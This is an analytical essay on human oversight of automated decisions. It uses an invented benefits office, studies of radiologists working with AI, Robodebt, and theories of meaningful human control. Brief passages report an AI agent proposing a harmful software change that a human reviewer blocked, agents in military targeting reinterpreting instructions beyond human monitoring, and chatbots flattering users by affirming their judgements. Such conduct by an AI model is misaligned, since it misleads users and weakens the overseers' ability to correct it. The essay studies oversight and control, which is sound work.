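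Linear sequential unmasking, which Itiel Dror and colleagues proposed in 2015, is meant to prevent this kind of circular reasoning. The examiner first analyses the crime-scene evidence and records what she sees and how confident she is. She receives the suspect's sample for comparison only after that. She may then revise her first analysis, but only within limits, and she must document any changes. The procedure withholds information irrelevant to her task, such as a suspect's confession.

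A benefits office could adapt this. The caseworker would read the applicant's documents and record a provisional decision and her level of confidence. The office would then show her any facts that only the machine had found, such as an employer's return that contradicts a payslip, and she would record a decision again. She would see the machine's recommendation last. If she then changed her decision but could not point to a new fact, the application would go to a colleague who did not know which answer was the machine's.

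This addresses the weakness in the heart-sound experiment, because the recommendation alone could no longer overturn a recorded judgement. It would not help when the evidence is wrong from the start, and it is unclear whether it would improve benefit decisions, because the procedure comes from laboratories that compare physical traces. The workers in Kong and colleagues' data recorded an answer first and then gave good advice too little weight, and restrictions on revising could make people even more reluctant to change their first answers.

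### The price of independence

In the invented office, judging every application independently takes 2,000 hours, while approving the machine's recommendations takes about 167. Settling 1,400 disagreements at twelve minutes each adds another 280 hours to independent judging. If the people approving recommendations catch no errors, and the further judge who settles disagreements is wrong in 10% of them, the office spends extra time for each wrong decision it avoids: roughly seven hours if errors are unrelated, and about 41 if r is 0.5.

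Spending seven hours to prevent a family from losing its income may be reasonable, and spending 41 might be too, but at 41 hours the office would probably do better to spend the money on new evidence. A cheap check of tax records that lowers r could prevent more errors than a second careful reading of the same file.

How much time judging first adds depends on what the person was doing before. In Everett and colleagues' trial, it added only about a minute to a case that took over ten, because the clinicians had to think through the case in either order. It would add more for a reviewer who has one minute to approve a recommendation, because they would have to start assessing the case themselves. Schlicker and colleagues point out that people who regularly make their own assessments may also keep the skill that reviewers risk losing.

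The other drawback is that the person has less information. AI advice raised the online workers' accuracy by 21 percentage points and the American clinicians' by 7 to 10, so an organisation that never showed it to the decision-maker could lose a lot of accuracy. Showing the advice late avoids most of this loss in an office, where an hour's delay rarely matters. In an emergency department, a warning about a dangerous drug combination should appear at once, even if it makes the doctor's judgment less independent.

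An office that does not have time to read every application blind could do so for only the 2,000 unusual ones, where the machine is weakest. That would take 400 hours, plus about 94 to settle disagreements. The office would need to be able to tell which applications are unusual.

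## Deciding some cases by people alone and others by machine alone

If the office can tell which applications are unusual, it could have caseworkers decide those without the machine and let the machine decide the rest on its own. The most detailed evidence on dividing cases this way comes from an experiment with chest X-rays.

### Radiologists, chest X-rays and an AI's estimates

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 227 professional radiologists assessed X-rays from 324 patients of Stanford University's healthcare system. An AI estimated the probability of each condition from the image alone. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw these estimates and, separately, whether they saw the patient's clinical history, such as the referring doctor's notes and laboratory results. Every radiologist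 worked under all four combinations. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Radiologists who saw its estimates shifted their own towards the AI's, but they took about 4% longer and were no more accurate on average. The average did not improve because seeing the estimate helped when the AI predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent, but made radiologists less accurate when its prediction was uncertain. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve their accuracy.

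Agarwal and colleagues explain this pattern with a model of how the radiologists combined the AI's evidence with their own:

reported odds = (own odds)ᵈ × (strength of the AI's evidence)ᵇ

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its estimate is when the condition is present than when it is absent. A radiologist who gave both sources full weight would have d and b equal to 1. The researchers estimated d at 0.88 and b at 0.26, so the radiologists gave the AI far too little weight. The radiologists also treated the AI's estimate as independent of what they had seen in the same X-ray, an error called correlation neglect.

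In the model, giving the AI too little weight makes its estimate less useful but never harmful. Ignoring the overlap can do harm by pushing the radiologist in the wrong direction. Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients, a radiologist who notices a shadow puts the probability at 70%, and the AI puts it at 40%. If she treats the AI's figure as independent evidence, she will raise her own, because 40% is above the 10% base rate. But if the AI usually gives a much higher figure for a shadow like this one, its 40% is a reason to lower hers.

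The researchers then worked out the best rule for assigning patients. It used the AI's estimate for each patient to choose between the AI alone, a radiologist alone, and a radiologist who could see the estimate. They counted $10 for each radiologist's reading plus a cost for each wrong decision, with a false alarm costing half as much as a missed diagnosis. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, the rule gave almost every case to the AI if a missed diagnosis cost less than $100. When a missed diagnosis cost far more, radiologists took part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's estimate.

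This left little for assisted radiologists to do. They did better than unassisted radiologists when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but the AI alone did better still. When the AI was unsure, assisted radiologists did worse than unassisted ones. Compared with sending every patient to an unassisted radiologist, the most accurate division reduced the harm from wrong decisions and saved about half the cost of reading.

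The result depends on how these radiologists used the AI, and that could change. If they had combined the evidence correctly, the best rule would have sent many more patients to a radiologist with AI. They had studied only 50 examples of the AI's output before they began. The radiologists whom Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues followed, by contrast, used their software for years and came to reject far fewer of its flags. The MASAI trial also found that radiologists could work well with AI support. Agarwal and colleagues add that their study covered one condition at a time, and that radiologists may behave differently once they know how the system chooses their cases.

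### The same data, a different mix

In *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed assessments by 159 of these radiologists. They trained a model to choose the best of the three arrangements for each patient and tested it on 65 X-rays. Unlike the original rule, the model used the X-ray image as well as the AI's estimate. They expressed the cost of a radiologist's time in units of accuracy, so at a cost of 0.02, a reading is worthwhile only if it brings the final estimate at least 2 percentage points closer to the specialists' verdict.

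The table gives the share of patients whom the model sent to a radiologist, with or without AI. A cardiomediastinal abnormality affects the heart or the central part of the chest.

| Cost of a reading | Airspace opacity | Cardiomediastinal abnormality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.8% | 78.5% |
| 0.02 | 53.8% | 1.5% |
| 0.05 | 7.7% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 0% | 0% |

When readings were free, the best single arrangement for all patients was, on average, a radiologist with AI, which the original rule had rarely chosen. Assisted radiologists outscored the AI alone on airspace opacity (0.771 to 0.697), but the AI alone scored higher on cardiomediastinal abnormalities (0.768 to 0.743).

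With 65 test patients, small differences could be due to chance. Gao and colleagues also scored the estimated probabilities, whereas the original rule minimised the cost of wrong decisions, so the results are not directly comparable. But the gap between the conditions at a cost of 0.02 is too large to ignore. A hospital should not assume that a division that works for one condition will work for another, or that it will remain the best after radiologists' time becomes more expensive.

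### Who sorts the applications

In the invented benefits office, the machine decides the 8,000 routine applications and gets 160 wrong. Caseworkers decide the 2,000 unusual ones. They spend 400 hours on these and get 200 wrong. The office makes 360 errors in total, compared with 500 if the machine decided everything, so caseworkers spend just under three hours for each error avoided.

This result does not depend on how often people and the machine make the same mistakes, because each application is judged only once. For the same reason, the office cannot discover errors through disagreements. Suppose the machine also judged the unusual applications blind, and a further judge settled the disputes and got 10% of them wrong. Total errors would fall to about 241 if the caseworkers' and machine's errors were unrelated, or 331 if their correlation was 0.5. This would take another 94 or 49 hours,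 respectively.

Now suppose the program that sorts the applications mistakes 200 unusual ones for routine. The machine gets 34 of them wrong, and the caseworkers get 180 of the remaining 1,800 wrong, so the total is 160 + 34 + 180 = 374 wrong decisions. A manager who watched only the total would hardly notice, and the caseworkers would have 40 fewer hours of work. But no person sees those 200 applications, and each applicant's risk of a wrong decision rises from 10% to 17%.

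The damage could easily be greater. The 17% is an average for all unusual applications, and the machine may be most likely to misjudge the ones that look routine to a sorting program. If it got half of the 200 wrong, the total would be 440, and the office would lose more than half the benefit of dividing the cases.

Whoever designs the sorting therefore holds much of the control. Under the rule in the X-ray study, the AI's estimate determined whether a radiologist saw the patient, so a patient whose condition the AI confidently missed might never reach one. The rule also depended on the weight given to a missed diagnosis, which a hospital manager could set without looking at an X-ray. Changing that weight moved the share of patients whom radiologists saw from almost none to about half.

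The office could send caseworkers a random sample of the applications the program had sorted as routine. Deciding 5% of the 8,200 from scratch would take 82 hours, and the sample would contain about ten of the misplaced applications. That might be enough to reveal the problem, but the office would still have to find the other 190 applicants.

Passing a case to a person can also affect how she decides it. In selective prediction, a system gives an answer only when it is confident. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports that this approach reduces the harm from automation bias overall but increases false negatives, in which people miss something that is present. People may assume that nothing is wrong when the system gives no answer. Gao and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people performed better when they knew that the AI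 had passed them the case but did not know its prediction. Telling caseworkers why an application has reached them may therefore help.

### A right to a human decision

Accuracy justifies leaving cases to people alone only as long as people decide those cases better than the machine. If an improved machine got just 8% of the unusual applications wrong, the office would make fewer errors by giving it those too. Anyone who still wanted people to decide them would need another reason, possibly that applicants have a right to a human decision, which EU data protection law recognises in a limited form.

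Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, points out that people design every algorithm and choose its data, so every automated decision already involves people at some stage. The right must therefore mean that a person exercises judgement after the machine has classified the individual. Huq considers four justifications for such a right against the state and concludes that none supports it in general.

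On the first point, accuracy, Huq replies that machines often make fewer errors than people on tasks that both can do. In 2018, after pressure from residents, Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective program for finding defective water pipes and went back to having people choose where to look, which uncovered far fewer. People may also make more errors than a machine while spreading them just as unequally between social groups.

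Another justification is that people have an interest in taking part in decisions about themselves and in having someone hear their reasons. Huq doubts that a human decision-maker necessarily serves this interest. A defendant may find a criminal court as baffling as an algorithm, and having a powerful stranger examine one's failings, perhaps with prejudice, can be humiliating. A machine's indifference might protect a person's dignity better. The remaining justifications are that the state owes people reasoned, individual decisions and that automation has wider effects on society, particularly on who holds power.

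Huq's reply about accuracy is convincing for averages, but an applicant has reason to care about her own case. In the invented office, a human decision lowers the risk of error from 17% to 10% for someone with irregular earnings, but raises it from 2% to 10% for a routine applicant. Huq also describes Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into it. Her story is a good argument for giving people access to someone who can check the facts, which demands less than having a person decide every case.

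The reply about dignity depends on how people feel, and Huq offers it as plausible. Some applicants may prefer a machine and others a person, which is a reason to let them choose. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object more broadly to the argument that machines should replace people because people decide badly. They argue that decisions about human beings involve special emotional and moral considerations, and that comparing error rates leaves them out.

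Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which would include protections for due process, privacy and equality. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* similarly supports better decisions, whether by humans or machines, and suggests that the public's preference for human decisions may fade. Such a right would do more for the 8,000 routine applicants than a hurried reviewer could. But one applicant cannot tell from her own refusal whether a machine is well calibrated, so the right would mean little unless someone tested the machine on many cases.

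In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) is more critical of the existing European right, concluding that it has failed in all its aims, from accurate decisions to individual dignity. Adam-Prassl wants the law to support human agency through other mechanisms, alongside or instead of people in the loop. These could include an opt-out and an independent appeal.

### Opting out and appealing

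An opt-out lets someone choose a human decision before the machine makes one. Noema's *The Right To Be Free From Automation* argues for this right. In the benefits office, an opt-out would protect some of the people the sorting program had put in the wrong group.

Letting applicants opt out could also increase errors. If 100 of the 200 misplaced applicants and 800 of the 8,000 routine ones opted out, caseworkers would make about seven fewer errors than the machine on the misplaced applications but 64 more on the routine ones. They would also need another 180 hours. Without extra staff, everyone on the human route would wait longer, including unusual applicants who had not chosen it. A routine applicant with no income might reasonably prefer an immediate decision from a machine that is wrong 2% of the time.

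People who understand the system and can wait would find the opt-out easiest to use. Organisations may also offer the human route only to those they value most. Levesque (2024) uses the term "analog privilege" for elites' exemption from automated systems that govern everyone else. In legal services, software serves people with little money while the well-off hire human lawyers, and on online platforms a select few receive human review of their posts. A public office could reduce this inequality by making the human route free and having staff offer it to applicants who seem to need it.

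An appeal comes after the decision, so it directs human time to people who believe the machine was wrong. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) argues for an individual right to contest AI decisions, based on due process, in addition to regulation of the whole system. *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In* (Crootof, 2019) describes a reported Estonian plan to clear a backlog by having an algorithm make the initial decision in contract disputes worth up to €7,000, with an appeal to a human judge. If most people accepted the quick decision, judges would have more time for those who did not.

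Such an appeal is separate from the machine only if the person who hears it does not use the system's analysis. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada that lacks this separation. An AI system would read the transcript and documents from an unemployment benefit hearing and recommend a ruling, which a human referee would review. The aim was to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes, which is too short for anyone to reconsider a contested hearing from scratch. The referee would sign the decision or, if they disagreed, revise it, and the agency would then investigate the discrepancy. An investigation might improve the system, but it also gives a busy referee a reason to sign.

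Even fully independent appeals will miss most errors. In the benefits office with faulty sorting, the machine makes 194 errors. Suppose that half are wrongful refusals, that a third of those applicants appeal, and that the reviewer is right 90% of the time. Appeals would then correct about 29 errors. Applicants rarely appeal against a mistaken approval. Those who win an appeal against a refusal have gone without money while they waited. The reviewer may also have prejudices or favour articulate applicants, so the office would need to compare outcomes between groups.

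### Stages reserved for people

An organisation can also reserve a stage of the work for people, however capable the machine becomes. *To boldly go where AI must not go alone* calls such stages "non-delegable junctures" and defines them as steps for which people have to write the standards of quality. Its example is qualitative content analysis, in which researchers interpret texts by sorting passages into categories. People still choose the background knowledge, refine the categories, and check the interpretation in discussion with others. In the proposed design, one AI agent helps develop the categories and a strictly separate agent applies them. Neither can alter the background knowledge that people have fixed.

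A benefits office could reserve the task of defining an unusual application for its staff in the same way, which would give people control over the sorting. This would cost less than having people decide every case, and it would barely delay applicants because staff would revise the definition only occasionally. It would also cover every applicant, including those who did not know how to ask for help. However, it would not help applicants whose circumstances staff had not foreseen, and a prejudiced definition would affect thousands of people. Reserved stages therefore work best alongside a way to get a human decision in individual cases.

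Huq suggests two limits that would also reserve whole decisions for people. Machines should not decide when there is nothing suitable to predict, for example when no available measure captures how well employees do their jobs. They also should not make decisions that require ethical judgement. Both limits remain as prediction improves, but the second is hard to apply because many otherwise routine welfare decisions contain questions that are partly moral, such as whether a claimant had a good reason for missing an appointment.

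### Where human judgement cannot be effective

Each of these routes depends on a person who can judge effectively. If no one can, it may be better to stop presenting human judgement as a safeguard and rely instead on testing, limits or prohibition.

*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (Davidovic, 2026) makes this case about AI agents in military targeting. Its main example is data fusion, which combines drone video, radar, intercepted messages and other reports into a single picture of the battlefield. A commander might tell an agent built on a large language model to find out which of several trucks is carrying a hostage. The agent would choose which sensors to use, interpret conflicting reports, set its own intermediate goals and draw on its memory of earlier events. Davidovic argues that the abilities that make such agents useful also transfer the most important judgements to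 them. Davidovic acknowledges that it is unclear how far armed forces have adopted agents for this work, but the US Department of Defense has announced plans to develop them for battle management.

One objection is that an officer would still make the final decision to strike. Davidovic compares the officer to a prosecutor who signs a charge against an innocent man because the police withheld a video that proved his alibi. An officer who sees only the evidence an agent has selected is in a similar position.

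Davidovic also doubts that people could supervise the agent in real time. The agent processes so much information that people would need another AI to monitor it, and they would then be judging whether the agents were working properly rather than whether the target was right. Careful human judgement during development is not enough either, because the agent reinterprets its instructions as circumstances change.

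Davidovic concludes that armed forces cannot justifiably use such agents for lethal targeting under current and foreseeable conditions, but rejects a ban as unrealistic because the technology is already spreading. Davidovic instead recommends limiting how far human judgement can be from the outcome, setting restrictions that no language model has to interpret, and developing new forms of testing, including tests of people and agents together. Davidovic calls a final sign-off without real influence "window-dressing" and thinks insisting on it distracts governments from measures that might work.

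The argument against relying on the sign-off is strong, but the proposed alternatives have a similar weakness. An agent that remembers earlier events and rewrites its plans may behave differently in battle than it did in testing. If neither tests nor people can reliably check it, the case for prohibition becomes stronger. The spread of the technology shows only that a ban would be hard to achieve. Davidovic leaves open whether a ban would be right in an ideal world. Armies could also accept the argument against relying on the sign-off and still keep the officer, who might occasionally prevent a killing.

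Removing a nominal reviewer is easier to defend for routine benefit applications. If reviewers spend one minute approving the machine's recommendation on each of the 8,000 applications, they spend about 133 hours in total. If they catch nothing, the office could stop this review, tell applicants that a machine decides, and spend the time on the unusual applications, covering a third of the 400 hours those need. The office can test the machine on past applications whose correct outcomes are known, pay arrears to anyone wrongly refused, and let applicants appeal to a person who works from the documents. It should also decide in advance what error rate would make it switch the machine off, because no employee would be checking the routine decisions.

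## Keeping overseers independent of those who run the system

If the benefits office lets the machine decide routine applications alone, someone has to measure its error rate and switch it off when the rate is too high. The claims manager knows the system best but would have a reason to leave it on. Without it, caseworkers would need 1,600 hours to decide the 8,000 routine applications, and the manager would have to find those hours. Someone who did not run the claims department could switch the machine off without having to clear the backlog.

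### Running a process and overseeing it

Baum and Laux use the term role duality for cases where one person both does a job that the process needs and oversees the process. They define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor a system and able to intervene when necessary, so as to reduce its risks substantially. An overseer can step in without taking part in every decision, but a caseworker whose approval releases each payment takes part in all of them. If her employer also makes her the overseer, she has to look for mistakes that she herself approved, and every pause to investigate puts her further behind. Baum and Laux list conflicts of interest and automation bias among the dangers, but they accept that she knows the work better than an outsider would because she does it.

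Overseers who are independent in one respect may not be in another. *Judges-in-the-loop* considers courts that might make judges responsible for overseeing the decision-support systems they use. Judges are independent of the government, but this doesn't separate them from software they consult in their own cases. Separation can help even when nobody planned it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a 2026 test in which an AI agent proposed a harmful change to outside software, and a human reviewer who had no part in the test refused it.

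Baum and Laux suggest, among other remedies, dividing oversight among people at different levels. In the benefits office, the caseworker would still monitor individual decisions, an analyst outside the claims department would study patterns across thousands of them, and a lawyer would check that the rules matched the statute. The analyst might discover that seasonal workers win far more appeals than other applicants, which no one could see from a single file. The lawyer might find that a consistently applied method had no legal basis. Because neither has to approve applications, finding a fault doesn't put them behind in their work. The caseworker still has her double role, but she is no longer the only safeguard. Gaube and colleagues add that an oversight layer may itself need further layers of human oversight.

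Their other remedy is to show the caseworker where she departs from an independent benchmark, which someone has to supply. A colleague could decide 5% of the applications blind, which would take 100 hours. A second model trained on the same old decisions would take less work, but it would probably repeat the first one's mistakes and make her look wrong when she had been right to override the first. Showing her the disagreement may not be enough, because she might abandon a correct answer, as some participants in the heart-sound experiment did. The disagreements should therefore also go to the analyst, who can tell whether they are becoming more common. Baum and Laux acknowledge that neither remedy removes the tension entirely.

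### Designing for distrust

*Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) assumes that even independent overseers will sometimes fail, because they lack competence or have bad incentives. The approach comes from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that people can trust democracies because their institutions do not take officials' good conduct for granted. Laux turns this idea into six principles, meant mainly for public bodies.

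Under the principle of justification, the benefits office would have to show that its overseers can do their jobs, preferably with test results. Caseworkers could review old applications whose correct outcomes are known, while the analyst could look for a fault planted in the figures. Laux notes that the two roles may need different skills. For example, a doctor who uses a medical system needs to know medicine, but its auditor may have more use for statistics. Safety is also easier to test than fairness, because people agree that injuries are bad but disagree about which distribution of errors is fair.

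Periodical mandates would limit auditors to a few years of service, because an auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to go easy on the client. Each change of auditor also loses experience, so Laux suggests combining some rotation with a minimum standard of competence. The new auditor could work alongside the old one for a few months.

Collective decisions protect against one corrupt or mistaken overseer, as a jury does. The draft EU AI Act that Laux examined required at least two people to confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition. Laux thinks a second person might discourage misconduct, but that a group of two will almost always be too small to improve accuracy. Suppose several people have to judge whether a suspected fault justifies switching the machine off, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, two people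 will disagree 18% of the time and have no way to settle it. With three, the majority will be wrong only 2.8% of the time:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

But if all three rely on the same briefing from the claims manager, they will tend to make the same errors, and the figure could be close to 10% again.

In Laux's principle of "limited competence of institutions", "competence" means powers rather than skill. Under this principle, the claims department would run the machine, the analyst would report to somebody else, and an outside body with its own technical staff could challenge the analyst's findings. Laux suggests that competition between oversight providers could support such checks, but that depends on who hires the providers. If the office hires them, they will compete to please it, which is the problem that rotation is supposed to reduce. A national audit office would have less reason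 to prefer a lenient provider.

Justiciability lets applicants challenge decisions, and accountability makes overseers answer for their failures. Laux raises the possibility of making negligent overseers liable for damages. This would be unfair to a caseworker with one minute per file, and it would worsen the problem Elish described, in which the nearest employee takes the blame. Liability makes more sense for people with the power to change the system. Under the last principle, transparency, the office would publish, in language applicants can follow, what its reviewers can change, how they performed in tests and whether they use AI themselves.

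Laux expects every applicable principle to improve overseers' incentives, but is less certain about the effect on their competence, which rotation could reduce. Laux draws these predictions from democratic theory and offers no measurements to support them.

### Permission before adoption

Laux borrows part of the justification principle from Green, who would require agencies to meet it before they use an algorithm. Green criticizes adding reviewers and instead proposes "institutional oversight", which begins with a written report by the agency.

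The report must first show that the algorithm should be used in the decision. Green would prohibit some uses, and cites arguments that facial recognition and predictive policing violate basic rights no matter how accurate they become. For other uses, this depends on how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. To count as trustworthy, an algorithm must have passed rigorous and transparent tests of accuracy and fairness, with a higher standard where errors do more harm.

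| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with the algorithm's help only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides, mostly or entirely | People decide, with the algorithm's help only where research shows a benefit |

In the invented office, routine applications would probably belong in the bottom left cell. Caseworkers would decide unusual applications alone, because these require more discretion and few people would trust a 17% error rate. Green's criteria therefore lead to much the same division of cases as the error rates did.

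An agency that wants people and an algorithm to work together must also show that they can do so. Green suggests laboratory experiments with members of the public, which are quick and cheap, followed by experiments with the professionals who would use the system. The agency could adopt the algorithm only if the results suggested that it would improve decisions and that people could oversee it as proposed, and until then everyone should assume that the oversight does not work.

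People may behave differently after such a test, as the radiologists did when they came to reject far fewer of their software's flags. Green therefore wants agencies to keep monitoring how staff use the algorithm, including whether they override it differently for different racial groups.

The agency then publishes its report, and cannot use the algorithm until the public or a democratically accountable body approves it. For local governments, Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. City departments that want surveillance technology must describe its uses, effects and governance in a public report. The city council discusses the report in an open meeting before it votes. For state and federal agencies, Green would adapt the American procedure for making regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, invites comments and explains how it has responded. Courts often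 check whether the agency took the comments seriously.

The council differs from an approval gate inside a pipeline because it judges the whole system before the system has produced any decisions for a reviewer to defer to. Agency leaders would also find it harder to blame staff, because they would have to answer for adopting a system without evidence that staff could oversee it, though Green would not make staff completely immune. A council could still approve a system that most voters like but that harms a small minority. Prohibiting certain uses offers some protection, but people first have to agree on what to prohibit.

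### What an outside overseer can change

An overseer outside the process can act on more than its decisions. Baum and Laux also list the AI system, the caseworker's software, the caseworker and the organisation around her as things an overseer could act on. In the benefits office, the analyst could have the power to raise a threshold, add a source of data, scrap a target of sixty approvals an hour or stop the AI system.

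Such changes can prevent far more errors than case review. If better data cut the machine's error rate on unusual applications from 17% to 12%, the office would make 100 fewer mistakes in every 2,000 of them. Even a fully conscientious reviewer, working at the pace the office allowed, could correct about 13. Amsterdam shelved Smart Check because of results from the whole pilot, which no employee could have seen in a single file. The city ran that pilot itself, so an operator can sometimes stop its own system, at least before coming to depend on it.

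But a person who studies totals can easily miss a serious failure that affects few people. Suppose that 40 of the unusual applicants are foster parents, and that the machine counts their allowances as earnings and wrongly refuses 36 of them. At its usual rate, it would have got about seven of the 40 wrong, so its total errors rise from 500 to 529, or from 5% to 5.3%. An analyst who rechecked a random 500 decisions would expect to find 26 errors instead of 25, and only about two of the decisions would involve foster parents. She would have no reason to suspect that 36 families had been wrongly refused money.

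The analyst therefore needs complaints and appeals, grouped by cause, as well as statistics. She also needs the power to make the office reopen past decisions, because correcting the model would not help those 36 families.

### When the operator controls the information

An outside overseer often knows only what the operator discloses. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, shows the harm that can result. It recovered more than A$750 million from almost 400,000 people, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public*. The scheme used income averaging, which spread a person's annual income evenly over the year. Someone who worked only in summer and correctly claimed benefits in winter could therefore appear to owe money. Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in robodebt rollout* reports that legal advice from 2014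 said averaging would require a change in the law.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, examined the scheme in 2017. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) concludes that a senior official intentionally misled or tried to mislead the Ombudsman, partly by leaving the 2014 advice out of a response. In InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023), an official from the Ombudsman's office says the Ombudsman would have publicly called for the government to scrap the scheme if the office had received this advice. That might have spared many thousands of people, far more than a caseworker could have helped by cancelling a single debt.

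Independence is therefore of little use without information. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) reports that Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants reviewers of automated decisions to have both. Stronger legal powers are one way to get overseers that information. The Commonwealth Ombudsman says in *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* that it will use all its powers where necessary. The commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* says the government has since implemented recommendations on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman, and that these and related reforms should prevent similar misconduct.

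That may be optimistic if the operator still selects the documents. A duty to answer honestly is a behavioural measure, and in 2017 the Ombudsman already had a statutory basis for requesting legal advice. A structural measure would give the overseer direct access to the agency's legal files and the system's records, and the right to contact the people affected.

Green's requirement to publish the justification would provide another source of information. Robodebt did go to elected politicians for approval, but Information Age reports that a manager misled officials in another department while the 2015 Cabinet submission was being prepared. If the agency had needed to publish its case for the scheme, outside lawyers could have asked what authorised income averaging.

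### Capture and lack of expertise

According to The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious to senior ACT public servant*, a royal commission found that the acting Ombudsman should have doubted the scheme's lawfulness even without the missing documents. The office did not seek outside legal advice, and its 2017 report avoided the question, which gave the scheme "a veneer of legitimacy". An ineffective ombudsman can make a whole scheme look sound, rather than just the one decision an individual reviewer handles.

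Multiple oversight bodies add little protection if each leaves the hardest question to another. In a passage reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the royal commission describes four institutional checks as ineffective, including the information commissioner's office and the tribunal that heard appeals.

Overseers can also become too close to the organisation they oversee, especially if it pays them or may employ them later. Fixed terms and funding that the organisation does not control would reduce this risk. Overseers who lack the necessary expertise can hire outside lawyers and statisticians if their budget allows. A city council can see that reviewers missed most of the planted errors in a test without understanding the model's code, but it needs someone independent to tell it whether the test was fair. Overseers should also state which questions they did not examine, so that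 nobody assumes they approved everything they didn't mention.

### Distance from the work

Separation may also deprive an overseer of practical knowledge. In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) argues that the quality of oversight depends on the relationships that professionals who use a system have with each other, with its developers, and with the people their decisions affect. Banks draws on work by Pakarinen and Huising, who found that expertise in fields such as radiology and policing develops through interaction and isn't simply an individual possession. For instance, a caseworker may learn to recognise a forged payslip by asking a colleague.

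Banks worries that AI will make such conversations rarer, because a precise score or a fluent text makes a colleague's advice seem unnecessary. A study Banks cites found that leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than people did, and that users preferred models that did so. Professionals who get used to this may become less willing to accept criticism. The study's finding is about chatbots, so it applies better to officials who discuss their cases with one than to those who receive a fraud score.

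Professionals who have relationships with developers can also help correct datasets and design ways to monitor a model, and they can point out where it fits badly with their work. An auditor who never meets these professionals may see that errors have increased but not be able to work out why.

The robodebt case supports Banks's argument. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) describes an assistant director who was uneasy in 2014 because nobody had tested the proposal with policy, legal or outside experts. A colleague shared her reservations but felt pressure to move the proposal forward quickly, and other public servants later said they had felt silenced. The outside bodies needed to hear these doubts from the people close to the work.

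The relationships that give an overseer knowledge can also lead to capture. An analyst who spends every day with claims managers may start to regard wrongful refusals as they do, as an unavoidable result of working quickly. She can still talk to them, but they should have no say in her appointment, pay or promotion, and no power to overrule her findings. She could also spend a week each quarter with the caseworkers, take confidential reports from staff and meet applicants whom the office has refused. She would probably learn about the foster parents much sooner from one of those meetings than from a random sample. To protect her own judgement, she could write down her reading of the figures and files before she hears the managers' explanation.

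## Tests that tell real control from symbolic control

An analyst who is independent of the claims managers may still be unable to help any applicant. Her control is symbolic if it satisfies a rule or reassures the public but would not change a wrong outcome. It is substantive if it would reliably prevent or correct wrong outcomes, or change the system that produces them. Her job description isn't enough to tell which kind of control she has, because the difference depends on what would happen if the system went wrong.

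### What the main accounts demand

Much of the philosophical work on this problem builds on Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They wrote mainly about autonomous weapons, because many governments wanted people to keep "meaningful human control" over them but nobody had settled what the phrase meant. They argue that a person's presence is not enough, since the person might only press a button by reflex when a light comes on. They draw on Fischer and Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of this process and derive two conditions, tracking and tracing.

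Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of human beings and to the relevant facts, so that it would act differently if those reasons or facts were different. A program that tells wolves from huskies in photographs illustrates a failure. It sorts new pictures correctly, but only because most of the wolves it learned from stood in snow, so it would call a husky in the snow a wolf. A benefits model that recognised seasonal workers by their postcode would fail in the same way when one of them moved.

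Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but think the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody then meets the condition, even though each group believes it is doing its job.

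Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the overseer. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

- Causal power: she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation, including what could go wrong and what would prevent it.
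- Self-control: she can choose any available course of action and carry it out, which someone exhausted or numbed by boredom may not manage.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risks and gives other people's interests suitable weight.

Anyone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the result, so Sterz and colleagues sum up effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. Effectiveness comes in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting.

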